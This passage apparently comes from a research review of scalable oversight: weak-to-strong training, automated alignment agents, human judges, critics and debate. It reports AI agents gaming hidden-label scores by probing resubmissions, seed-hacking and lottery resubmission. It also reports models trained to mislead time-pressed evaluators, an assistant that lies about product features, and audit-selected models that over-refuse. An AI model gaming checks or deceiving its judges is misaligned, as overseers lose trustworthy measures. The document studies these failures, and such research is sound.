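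Wen and colleagues' explanation is that Sonnet 4's own preferences on these comparisons were too weak to correct the labels. This corresponds to the last row of the posterior table, where the teacher's label decides the answer because the prior is near 50%. They suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they asked it only for a single letter, A or B. Letting it reason before choosing might have produced a clearer prior. This explanation is plausible but untested. The agents' methods may instead depend on features of the small models and datasets on which the agents developed them.

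### Scores from hidden labels

The research group EleutherAI notes that PGR is normally a final measurement on a separate test set. The nine agents instead received a PGR whenever they asked, and used it to decide what to try next. Their students trained on weak labels, but the agents chose training methods using scores based on correct labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods.

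Selection alone can inflate such a score. If 200 methods all had a true PGR of 0.50 and each measurement had a random error of about 0.05, the best would appear to score about 0.64. An effect of that size can't account for most of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97, and the 0.94 in mathematics makes luck even less likely. But a developer whose model is more capable than every available judge has no correct labels for computing a PGR. The developer has to find a method on tasks that have labels, and the method then has to work on tasks that don't, so the transfer results matter more than the 0.97.

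The scores also leaked the hidden labels. Suppose there are 1,000 test questions, and the teacher gets 60% of them right and the ceiling model 80%. Changing one prediction then moves the PGR by 0.005, up or down. An agent can therefore change a single answer, resubmit and read off the correct label. Some agents did this for the five questions about which they were least certain. Others took further shortcuts:

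- In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher.
- On the coding task, agents ran the programs on tests they had written and used the outcomes as labels.
- Agents also worked out which programs came from the same language model and whether that model's programs were mostly right or wrong.
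- One agent tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation.

The researchers predicted none of these shortcuts, and new ones appeared after they blocked the old ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. The agents found so many shortcuts in the mathematics and coding tasks that the researchers used only the chat task for the search. Anthropic states that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts.

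These entries show that a high PGR doesn't establish that weak supervision worked. A program that runs the code could reach a PGR of 1 with no teacher. The deliberately different test questions didn't reveal the problem, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on them. Earlier experiments used language-model judges, whose errors agents could exploit. The correct labels had no such errors, but the agents could still raise the score without solving the intended problem.

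### Claude Sonnet 5 and a stronger model

A second study, from August 2026, examined models' behaviour rather than classification. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train ten kinds of fault out of open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, inventing facts and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, the agents tried to raise scores on several benchmarks, and they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

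In those experiments, the agents were far more capable than the models they trained. In a further test, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 to train, before that model had received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The capability gap was small, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and Opus 4.8 scoring 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

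Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours, and the best contained about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public data. Training on that dataset closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which went through the full alignment procedure, closed 72%, but Anthropic describes that procedure as roughly 15,000 times less efficient.

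Sonnet 5 proposed training data for a stronger model, and a separate audit judged which proposal was best. A bad proposal scored low in the audit and wasted only time. Under these conditions, a weak proposer can succeed by making many attempts and keeping what passes, as a generator can improve with a good test suite. The experiment shows that the source of the training data can be slightly weaker than the model that learns from it, but it provides no direct evidence about how weak a judge can be.

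### How far the audit can be trusted

The audit tool, Petri, has one language model invent situations that might provoke bad behaviour and converse with the model under test. Another rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. For the Opus test, one audit covered all ten faults, and Chen and colleagues rejected any dataset that made any fault significantly worse. They also rejected datasets that made the model refuse more harmless requests or notice more often that it was being tested.

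Two week-long runs on open models show why these extra checks were necessary. In one, Opus 4.8 agents used the same kind of audit to train a 32-billion-parameter model. The best accepted version scored 21.6, on a scale where 100 means perfect behaviour on all ten faults. A rejected version scored 48.0 but refused many more harmless requests, so selecting on the audit score alone would have favoured a less useful model. Of the 73 versions that failed a check, 69 refused too readily. The other run, on a 72-billion-parameter model, followed the same pattern.

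A narrow judge caused a similar problem. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two related ones. Even with several benchmarks, a higher benchmark score did not always mean better behaviour. In audits of four methods against deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, the top-ranked method 5.7 and a mid-ranked method 5.4. The difference between the two methods is within the margin of error, so the agents' later progress on the benchmarks may have added little safety.

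The checks on general ability were also loose. The winning methods made the small models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The methods still passed because the check could not reliably detect losses below about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues closed the leak that had let the April agents read off labels. Their agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the 39 became a reported result. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

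The 65% for Opus 4.8 is less reliable than the results for the small models, because it comes from the same audit used to pick the winner from more than 50 attempts. In the study's standard audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the situations and rated the conversations. If it did so here too, an older and probably weaker model was judging Opus 4.8, with no stronger measure to show which failures it missed.

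## People judging models that can outperform them

On tasks with no answer key, such as giving medical advice or writing a business report, expert opinion is often the best measure of quality that developers have. Developers still depend on it when the model does the work better than the experts.

People sometimes misjudge answers because they lack knowledge, and sometimes because they lack time or reference material. A reader who knows no chemistry has a capability gap and will not find the error in a synthesis plan, however long she looks. A chemist may miss the same error because she has three minutes and no reference book, but more time would help her because she has no capability gap. Training uses only the judges' verdicts, so if the two judges make the same mistakes, they affect the model being trained in the same way.

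### An experiment with hurried judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human-like rewards makes a model better or only more convincing. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python programs. The gold standard for reading was the answer that three to five people had chosen without a time limit, and for programming it was about 34 tests per problem.

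The researchers then hired people to judge the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. The judges were paid more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew which version of the model had written an answer.

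The training rewards came from reward models and program tests, not from these evaluators. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where anonymous users compare two models' answers. The task-specific one was trained on data from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple inputs.

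| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness hardly improved. The false-positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain why the rates rose.

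### Why approval alone is misleading

The approval rate combines two kinds of accepted answers:

approval = (share right × true-positive rate) + (share wrong × false-positive rate)

Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right, and evaluators accept 35 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so approval is 55%. If training leads the generator to explain its right answers more clearly, evaluators might accept 45 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Approval rises to 65%, and users benefit even though the number of right answers has not changed. But approval also rises to 65% if evaluators accept 35 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and then users rely on ten more wrong answers. A developer who tracks only approval can't distinguish the two cases. The higher false-positive rates in the table suggest the second, harmful case.

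The verdicts also became less useful for further training. With the general reward model, about half of the reading answers were right both before and after training. When exactly half are right, the error rate is (1 − J)/2, where J is again the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. By that formula, J fell from about 0.18 to 0.04, so after training the verdicts carried almost no information about which answers were right. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

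The programming model's mistakes show how this can happen. After training, it wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full suite. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the suite but failed the evaluator's first test. The reward had favoured programs that pass the simple checks evaluators had time to run.

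### Time limits and reward design

The three- and ten-minute limits affected only how many wrong answers the evaluators caught, not the training rewards or the gold standard, and they were the same before and after training. The evaluators also stayed careful. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

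A control experiment suggests that the reward was the main cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers, correctness rose, and the false-positive rate increased much less than it had with the human-like rewards, even though the evaluators worked under the same kind of time pressure. Evaluators might still have caught more errors with more time, but the researchers did not vary the time limit or compare evaluators of different skill.

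The reward for the reading task also had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it. The generator was given only a fragment of the passage, under 500 tokens long. GPT-4o compared the fragments with the full texts and judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the fragments.

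Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and prompted for written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the lost improvement was therefore due to the missing text.

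According to the critique, Wen and colleagues regard the limited information as part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check a long source. That is reasonable to study, but their paper presents the setup as standard RLHF and doesn't mention the missing passages. The programming task had milder problems. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation.

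The measured rise in human error is real, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF misleads people. It is better evidence that a judge with no access to the facts trains a generator to argue well. The judges' skill was not the obstacle in the reading task, since people with unlimited time had written the answer key and the model being judged was right only about half the time.

### Persuasion and limited attention

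Newer models are much more persuasive than the ones in that experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

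| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved over control | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Another eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have said in their place, did not significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

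The AI's main advantage seems to be volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

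An evaluator who reacts this way would reward a generator for making more claims, whether or not they were true. Checking 37 claims takes about three times as long as checking 12, so an evaluator can run out of time on a long answer even if she could check each claim.

However, the experiments do not show that training on human judgments fails. The participants were giving opinions on policies, which have no correct answers to check against, and nobody asked them to find errors or paid them for accuracy. The researchers had instructed the models to persuade, and nobody trained a model on the participants' ratings. Persuasion can also move people towards the truth. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the shift in opinion the AI had produced had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this fading would do little to protect training, because an evaluator usually gives a verdict immediately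 after reading the answer.

Two results cast doubt on shorter answers as a precaution for developers who use human judges. The slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, and Kenton and colleagues found that forcing a generator to write in short steps made training against a language-model judge worse.

### How often experts agree

Experts often disagree about the work of capable models even when they have plenty of time. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI asked professionals to compare AI-written and human-written work products from 44 occupations, such as legal documents and financial spreadsheets, without being told who had produced which. A comparison took over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a preference for the model's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's work as 0, and defined the agreement between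 two experts as

agreement = 1 − |score of expert 1 − score of expert 2|

Average agreement was 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected if two people picked winners by tossing coins. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. The study used 2025 models, the best of which matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, so agreement may be lower for current models.

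Agreement is different from accuracy. If each comparison had a right answer and two experts were each right with probability a, independently of each other, they would agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Ignoring ties, 70.8% agreement would mean each expert was right 82% of the time, which is easily enough to train on. A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. But if experts tend to make the same mistakes, they can agree often and still be wrong. They may also disagree about matters of taste, such as formatting, where neither is mistaken.

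Training can lead a model to make mistakes that most judges miss, because it rewards answers that fool them. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a wrong answer to a reading question had a 46.7% chance of fooling an evaluator before training with the general reward model and a 70.2% chance afterward. If every wrong answer had the same chance of fooling each evaluator, a majority vote of three would accept 45% of wrong answers before training and 79% after. At the higher rate, adding evaluators would increase the number of accepted mistakes.

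In medicine, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) had two physicians per case check whether answers by Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 met a list of written criteria. Their agreement was 0.756 on a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and equals 1 when two raters always agree. In an earlier English benchmark that shares some of these cases, physicians' agreement on the shared cases was 0.728. Agreement therefore did not collapse with newer models, although the two benchmarks used different answers and physicians. Detailed criteria probably help, since it is easier to check whether an answer mentions a drug interaction than to rate the answer as a whole.

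On one set of cases in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians scoring medical answers agreed with each other 77% of the time, and Claude agreed with the physicians 82% of the time. But no untuned model matched the physicians' agreement with each other on all five tasks, so an untuned model would not be a reliable replacement for them.

Disagreement between experts matters most when the answers are close in quality. In a small study of AI agents for cancer research, *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts' ratings of the same output differed by 0.67 points on average, while the two kinds of agent differed by only 0.39 points. With enough experts and outputs, random disagreement averages out and the better agent becomes clear. But as the differences shrink, a developer needs more ratings to confirm each improvement.

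The lowest agreement comes from *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy. People who labelled the outcomes of research questions agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two frontier models from different companies reached 0.60 with each other but agreed much less with the people. The study had too few human raters to show who was right, and the models may agree only because they have similar tendencies.

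### What more time and information can do

The main reply to all this is that experts can take longer, run tests, consult colleagues, use an AI critic or wait to see how the advice turns out. The reading task supports this, since people without a time limit produced its answer key. In medicine, *ClinEdge* (2026) had a panel of nineteen physicians review the grades for 224 answers by frontier models. The physicians settled disagreements by discussion and majority view, and gave failing grades to answers that reached the right option by misreading the case. But the study doesn't report how much more accurate the review made the grades than a single physician's would have been.

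Tools help only if the judge knows how to use them. The programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could run the code, but they still misjudged 45.7% of the programs the model wrote after training. To catch a faulty program, they had to think of an input on which it would fail. More time would let them try more inputs, but it would help less if they did not understand the problem well enough to know which inputs to try.

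Waiting for the outcome can make up for a judge's lack of skill, because it is easier to see that advice has failed than to predict that it will. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, while the customer had to rely on what the assistant said. The true value of a conversation was −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked a required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 if the customer bought a suitable product, depending on its price. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer and supplied the ratings, and a smaller Llama model was the assistant.

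When the customer rated the conversation immediately, training raised satisfaction while the true value fell below zero. The assistant learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it did not. When the customer found out whether the chosen product met the requirement before rating the conversation, both satisfaction and true value rose. The judge was the same model in both cases, so the difference came from the information it had when it gave the rating.

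The outcomes were simulated, but Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be perfect. An assistant can gain from raising a customer's hopes if the customer rates it on what they expect from the purchase. Having a separate simulator determine what happens after the purchase, without seeing the conversation, prevents this because the assistant's words can't influence any mistakes the simulator may make.

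This works well for televisions because someone can look up their features. It is harder to apply to a research plan or an economic policy, where the result may take years to arrive and depend on many things besides the advice. A simulator would have to predict those results, which may be harder than judging the plan directly. For such tasks, developers have to rely on experts who judge carefully but can handle only a few cases.

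### Making scarce expert judgments go further

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies tasks that experts can judge well, but not often enough to train a model directly. Its experiments used a stronger language model in place of the human expert. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories by Qwen3-8B. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for experiments in AI alignment research.

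They first trained each generator directly on the expert's scores, which raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. Here the PGR is the share of that gain achieved by a method that uses fewer expert evaluations. Direct training on stories took roughly 150,000 expert evaluations. If each took an hour, about as long as a *GDPval* comparison, one person would need 75 years of full-time work to complete them.

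The cheapest alternative was to use a copy of the generator as the judge. This recovered 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for research plans before the expert's scores began to fall, usually within a few hundred steps. Ye and Benton therefore brought the expert back periodically to write detailed feedback on the generator's latest outputs. They used this feedback to update the weak judge, then continued training.

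| How the weak judge learned from the expert | Stories: PGR | Stories: saving in expert evaluations | Plans: PGR | Plans: saving in expert evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring guides added to its instructions | up to 35% | 50-fold | about 35% | 30-fold |
| Fine-tuning on a small amount of feedback | about 80% | up to 20-fold | 100% | 10-fold |
| Fine-tuning on a large amount of feedback | 100% | 3-fold | 100% | under 10-fold |

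The scoring guides helped with stories, but on research plans the weak judge did no better with them than without them. Fine-tuning changed the judge more deeply and made it harder to exploit. For stories, the 20-fold saving would cut the 75 years of work to less than four, which a small team of experts could do in a year.

The written feedback mattered more than the scores. When the researchers trained a judge to predict only the expert's scores, the generator began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update, even with as much data as in the table's last row. A judge trained on the written feedback without the scores did as well as one trained on both. A judge can learn what to look for in other stories from an explanation such as "the ending contradicts the opening", while a score of 62 could have many causes.

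Experts also had to tell the researchers when to stop. In the experiments with scoring guides, most of the expert evaluations were used to choose between versions of the judge and to check whether the generator had started to exploit it. Checking early was important because the damage was hard to reverse. Later updates to the guides brought little further improvement, even when the judge's scores again correlated with the expert's.

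These results come from two tasks, with one or two runs per method. The expert was also much more capable than the generator, so the experiments show how to get more use out of good judgments, not how to replace them. Ye and Benton could detect overoptimization because the expert's scores fell. They would not have had that warning if the generator had fooled the expert too, as happened with the gold standard of Liu and colleagues.

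## Judges assisted by debate and critique

A person who judges a long piece of work alone has to find its flaws before she can weigh them. A model could find them for her. Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. A human reviewer would miss many of the bugs, but if a second model points to a line and gives an input on which it fails, she can check that claim fairly easily.

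Leike sorts tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks unaided. At level two they need an assistant, but the assistant's work, such as reporting a bug, is a level-one task that they can check. At level three they need an assistant whose work is at level two, and so on. If this works, each level lets people judge models that are further beyond their own ability. Leike thinks the main difficulty is knowing which level a task is on, because a person who gets this wrong will trust an assistant she can't check.

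### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

The scheme assumes that a model can put what it knows about an answer into words. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* tested this by adding a third quantity, critique, to the two in the GD gap. Generation (G) is the quality of an ordinary answer, and discrimination (D) is the quality of the answer the model picks, here from two. Critique (C) is the quality of the answer picked from two by comparing the flaws the model describes. A person checks whether each flaw is real and how serious it is, and the answer with the less serious flaw is chosen.

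Suppose half of a model's answers are right, so two answers to the same question differ in correctness half the time. If the model's discrimination picks the right one in 90% of those cases, D is 70%. If its critiques lead to the right one in 70% of them, C is 60%. The 10-point difference reflects flaws that the model can detect but not explain. The model can warn a human judge that such an answer is flawed, but she has to take the warning on trust, and if she does, the model is doing the judging.

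The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. One critique said that a summary set in a medieval kingdom should mention that the setting is a video game, which anyone with the text can check. On the summaries, D (how well the model tells good answers from bad ones) exceeded C (how well its critiques expose flaws) by about the same amount for small and large models. D also exceeded C on a logic task, while C was higher on addition and reading comprehension. The comparison favours C in one respect, because a checker discards false critiques and so a model can gain by guessing. D may have benefited from clues that no critique could use, such as a careless author's writing style.

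Saunders and colleagues also gave people eight model-written critiques while they looked for flaws in summaries. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot, and people found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the flaws reported with critiques valid, compared with 73% without, so the help did not make people much less careful. With critiques, people reported flaws in 78% of the model's summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

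These people could do the task themselves in about ten minutes at most, so the critiques mainly made up for limited attention. The experiment doesn't show how much critiques would help someone who lacked the knowledge to judge a summary.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI repeated the experiment two years later with a stronger critic and a harder task. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors added subtle bugs to the code, described each one, and then ranked several critiques of the edited code. The researchers used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF. Because the contractors knew about the planted bugs, they could easily see which critiques had caught them. Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse.

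One program was supposed to open only files inside the directory "/safedir", and checked whether each file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT detected that paths in directories with similar names would also pass. For instance, the path of a file in "/safedir-old" also begins with "/safedir".

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than human contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about fifty minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower score mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular code libraries, then to the difficulty of some bugs. More patience would fix the first problem, so only part of the difference reflects a capability gap.

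Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons on bugs that ChatGPT itself had made. The CriticGPT paper's abstract says the comparisons were with human critiques, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says they were with ChatGPT's critiques.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft and deleted or edited its comments, their reviews covered about as many serious problems as the model's alone and included fewer nonexistent bugs, though still more than reviews by unassisted people. OpenAI reports that raters preferred these joint reviews to those of unassisted people more than 60% of the time.

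A critic that lists more problems finds more real bugs but also invents more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would produce the best training data. A bad program can earn a reward if the critic misses its bug, and a good one can lose its reward if the critic invents a convincing bug.

The critic was also useful on answers that didn't involve code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a flaw that substantially lowered the rating. When second raters checked flawless-rated answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. Part of the difference arises because the first group included only answers the critic had flagged.

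### How debate and consultancy work

A person who reads a critique still hears from only one model. Debate adds an opponent. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to supervise strong models. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used rules of the following kind:

1. Two debaters receive the same question and argue for different answers.
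2. In the first round both speak at once, without seeing each other's argument.
3. In later rounds they attack each other's claims, revise their own and respond to the judge's comments.
4. The judge ends the debate and gives each answer a probability. A debater wins by persuading the judge.

Proponents of debate hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. A debater defending a false answer has to keep every step of the argument convincing, while the opponent needs to refute only one.

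Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge hears no opposition. In the original version, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, it argues for the answer it came up with. The version matters because a judge who hears only a skilled advocate for an assigned wrong answer will often be misled, so debate can look good merely because consultancy does so badly.

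### Missing evidence and weaker reasoning

The most encouraging results come from judges who lacked a document that the debaters had read. In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan et al., 2024), the document was a story, and the judge chose between two answers to a question about it. Without a debate, language model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. After a debate, language model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%.

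When a judge lacks evidence, a debater can supply it by quoting the right sentence. If the judge has the whole problem in front of her and still can't see the error, she has a capability gap and needs an argument that breaks the problem into steps she can follow.

Debate has helped less when the judge can see the same material as the debaters but is less capable. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage on reading tasks shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than from better reasoning. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), weaker models judged stronger ones in mathematics, coding and logic. The judges could see the problem, and debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than on the reading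 tasks.

The debaters' skill matters even when the evidence is hidden. Kenton and colleagues (2026) recount that in two 2022 studies, short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on reading questions. In 2023, longer debates between skilled people did significantly improve accuracy, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not.

### Five pairs of models on code and logic

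In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate in which the judge could see all the information. The strong model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the answer and why. The two then argued for another round, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

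The judges were scored by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of answers the judge called wrong that really were wrong with the share of wrong answers the judge caught. The F1 score for right answers is calculated the same way. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because it catches no errors. A judge that accepts 60 of the right answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 76%.

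The table shows how many problems each model solved alone and how many points of macro-F1 debate added over consultancy. The last column shows how often a review of correct verdicts found that the judge had done its own checks, with the figure for consultancy first and debate second.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solved alone | Gain from debate | Judge's own checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
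| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero. The size of the capability gap doesn't explain which judges debate helped. The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap in solve rates, between eight and nine points, yet debate helped the judge in only one of them. It also helped Gemini 3 Flash, which was 50 points behind its debater.

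Part of the 14-point gain from debate for the larger Qwen pair came from the wording of the instructions. With simpler instructions, the judge did better in consultancy, and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. The researchers did not repeat this check on the logic puzzles.

For the three pairs that benefited, debate reduced the share of wrong answers the judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. J, the measure used for test suites (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate), therefore rose by roughly 7 to 10 points.

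### Why better checking than solving was not enough

All the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone but judged 76% to 91% of answers correctly. Elasky and colleagues found that this difference did not predict whether a critic would help a judge, because it compares a model only with itself, and the judge is also better at checking than at solving.

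A critic's usefulness depends on whether it checks answers better than the judge does. Suppose a critic solves 65% of problems and correctly judges 80% of answers. If the judge alone also gets 80% right, the critic has little to add, even though it checks much better than it solves. If the judge alone gets 65% right, it could gain up to 15 points by following the critic. On the gpt-oss pair, the critic's macro-F1 was slightly below that of a judge that saw only the problem and the answer, but on the smaller Qwen pair it was 0.7 points above.

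The judge also has to check what the critic says. In one successful case, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The program treated the task as impossible only when s was below n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1 and gave a case that would fail. The judge worked through n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible sum is 5, and rejected the program. Without the critic, the same judge had retraced the sample cases and accepted it.

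In a failed case from the gpt-oss pair, a program gave the right result for every n from 1 upward but not for n = 0. The critic pointed this out, but the judge confidently dismissed the objection after writing a table of checks that credited the program with a special rule for n = 0 that the code did not contain. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe this as treating the critic's words as testimony to summarise instead of a claim to verify.

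Both conditions failed on the same two pairs, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. The researchers treat the explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairs.

The back-and-forth of debate didn't measurably help. Judges who saw only the critic's first statement did as well as judges who saw the whole exchange, and on the three successful pairs their verdicts matched 94% to 99% of the time. Whenever these judges saw the critic, their macro-F1 was also within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have used the critic's verdict directly and lost little. A separate judge becomes valuable when the critic might mislead, for example because it was trained to win, which these critics were not.

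Critics can also fail because a valid objection doesn't always settle the question. In pilot debates about mathematics, the models often reached the correct final answer through nonsensical steps. A critic who exposes such a step has found a real flaw, but a judge ruling on the final answer should still accept that answer.

### A weak model as the critic

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, June 2026) reverses the roles by having the weak model criticise the strong one. The weak model suggests a direction for revision, such as checking a boundary case or a missing condition, but doesn't solve the problem or give a verdict. The strong model then rewrites its answer, and it can use a hint that the weak model could not have followed up itself.

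They first tried this without any training. The table gives the share of correct answers at the first attempt.

| Test | Strong model, weak model | Strong model alone | After the weak critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Phi-4 14B, Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Phi-4 14B, Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 1.7B | 71.7% | 75.0% |

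The mathematics test had 60 problems, so the gain there amounts to two problems. The weak model alone solved only 40% of them.

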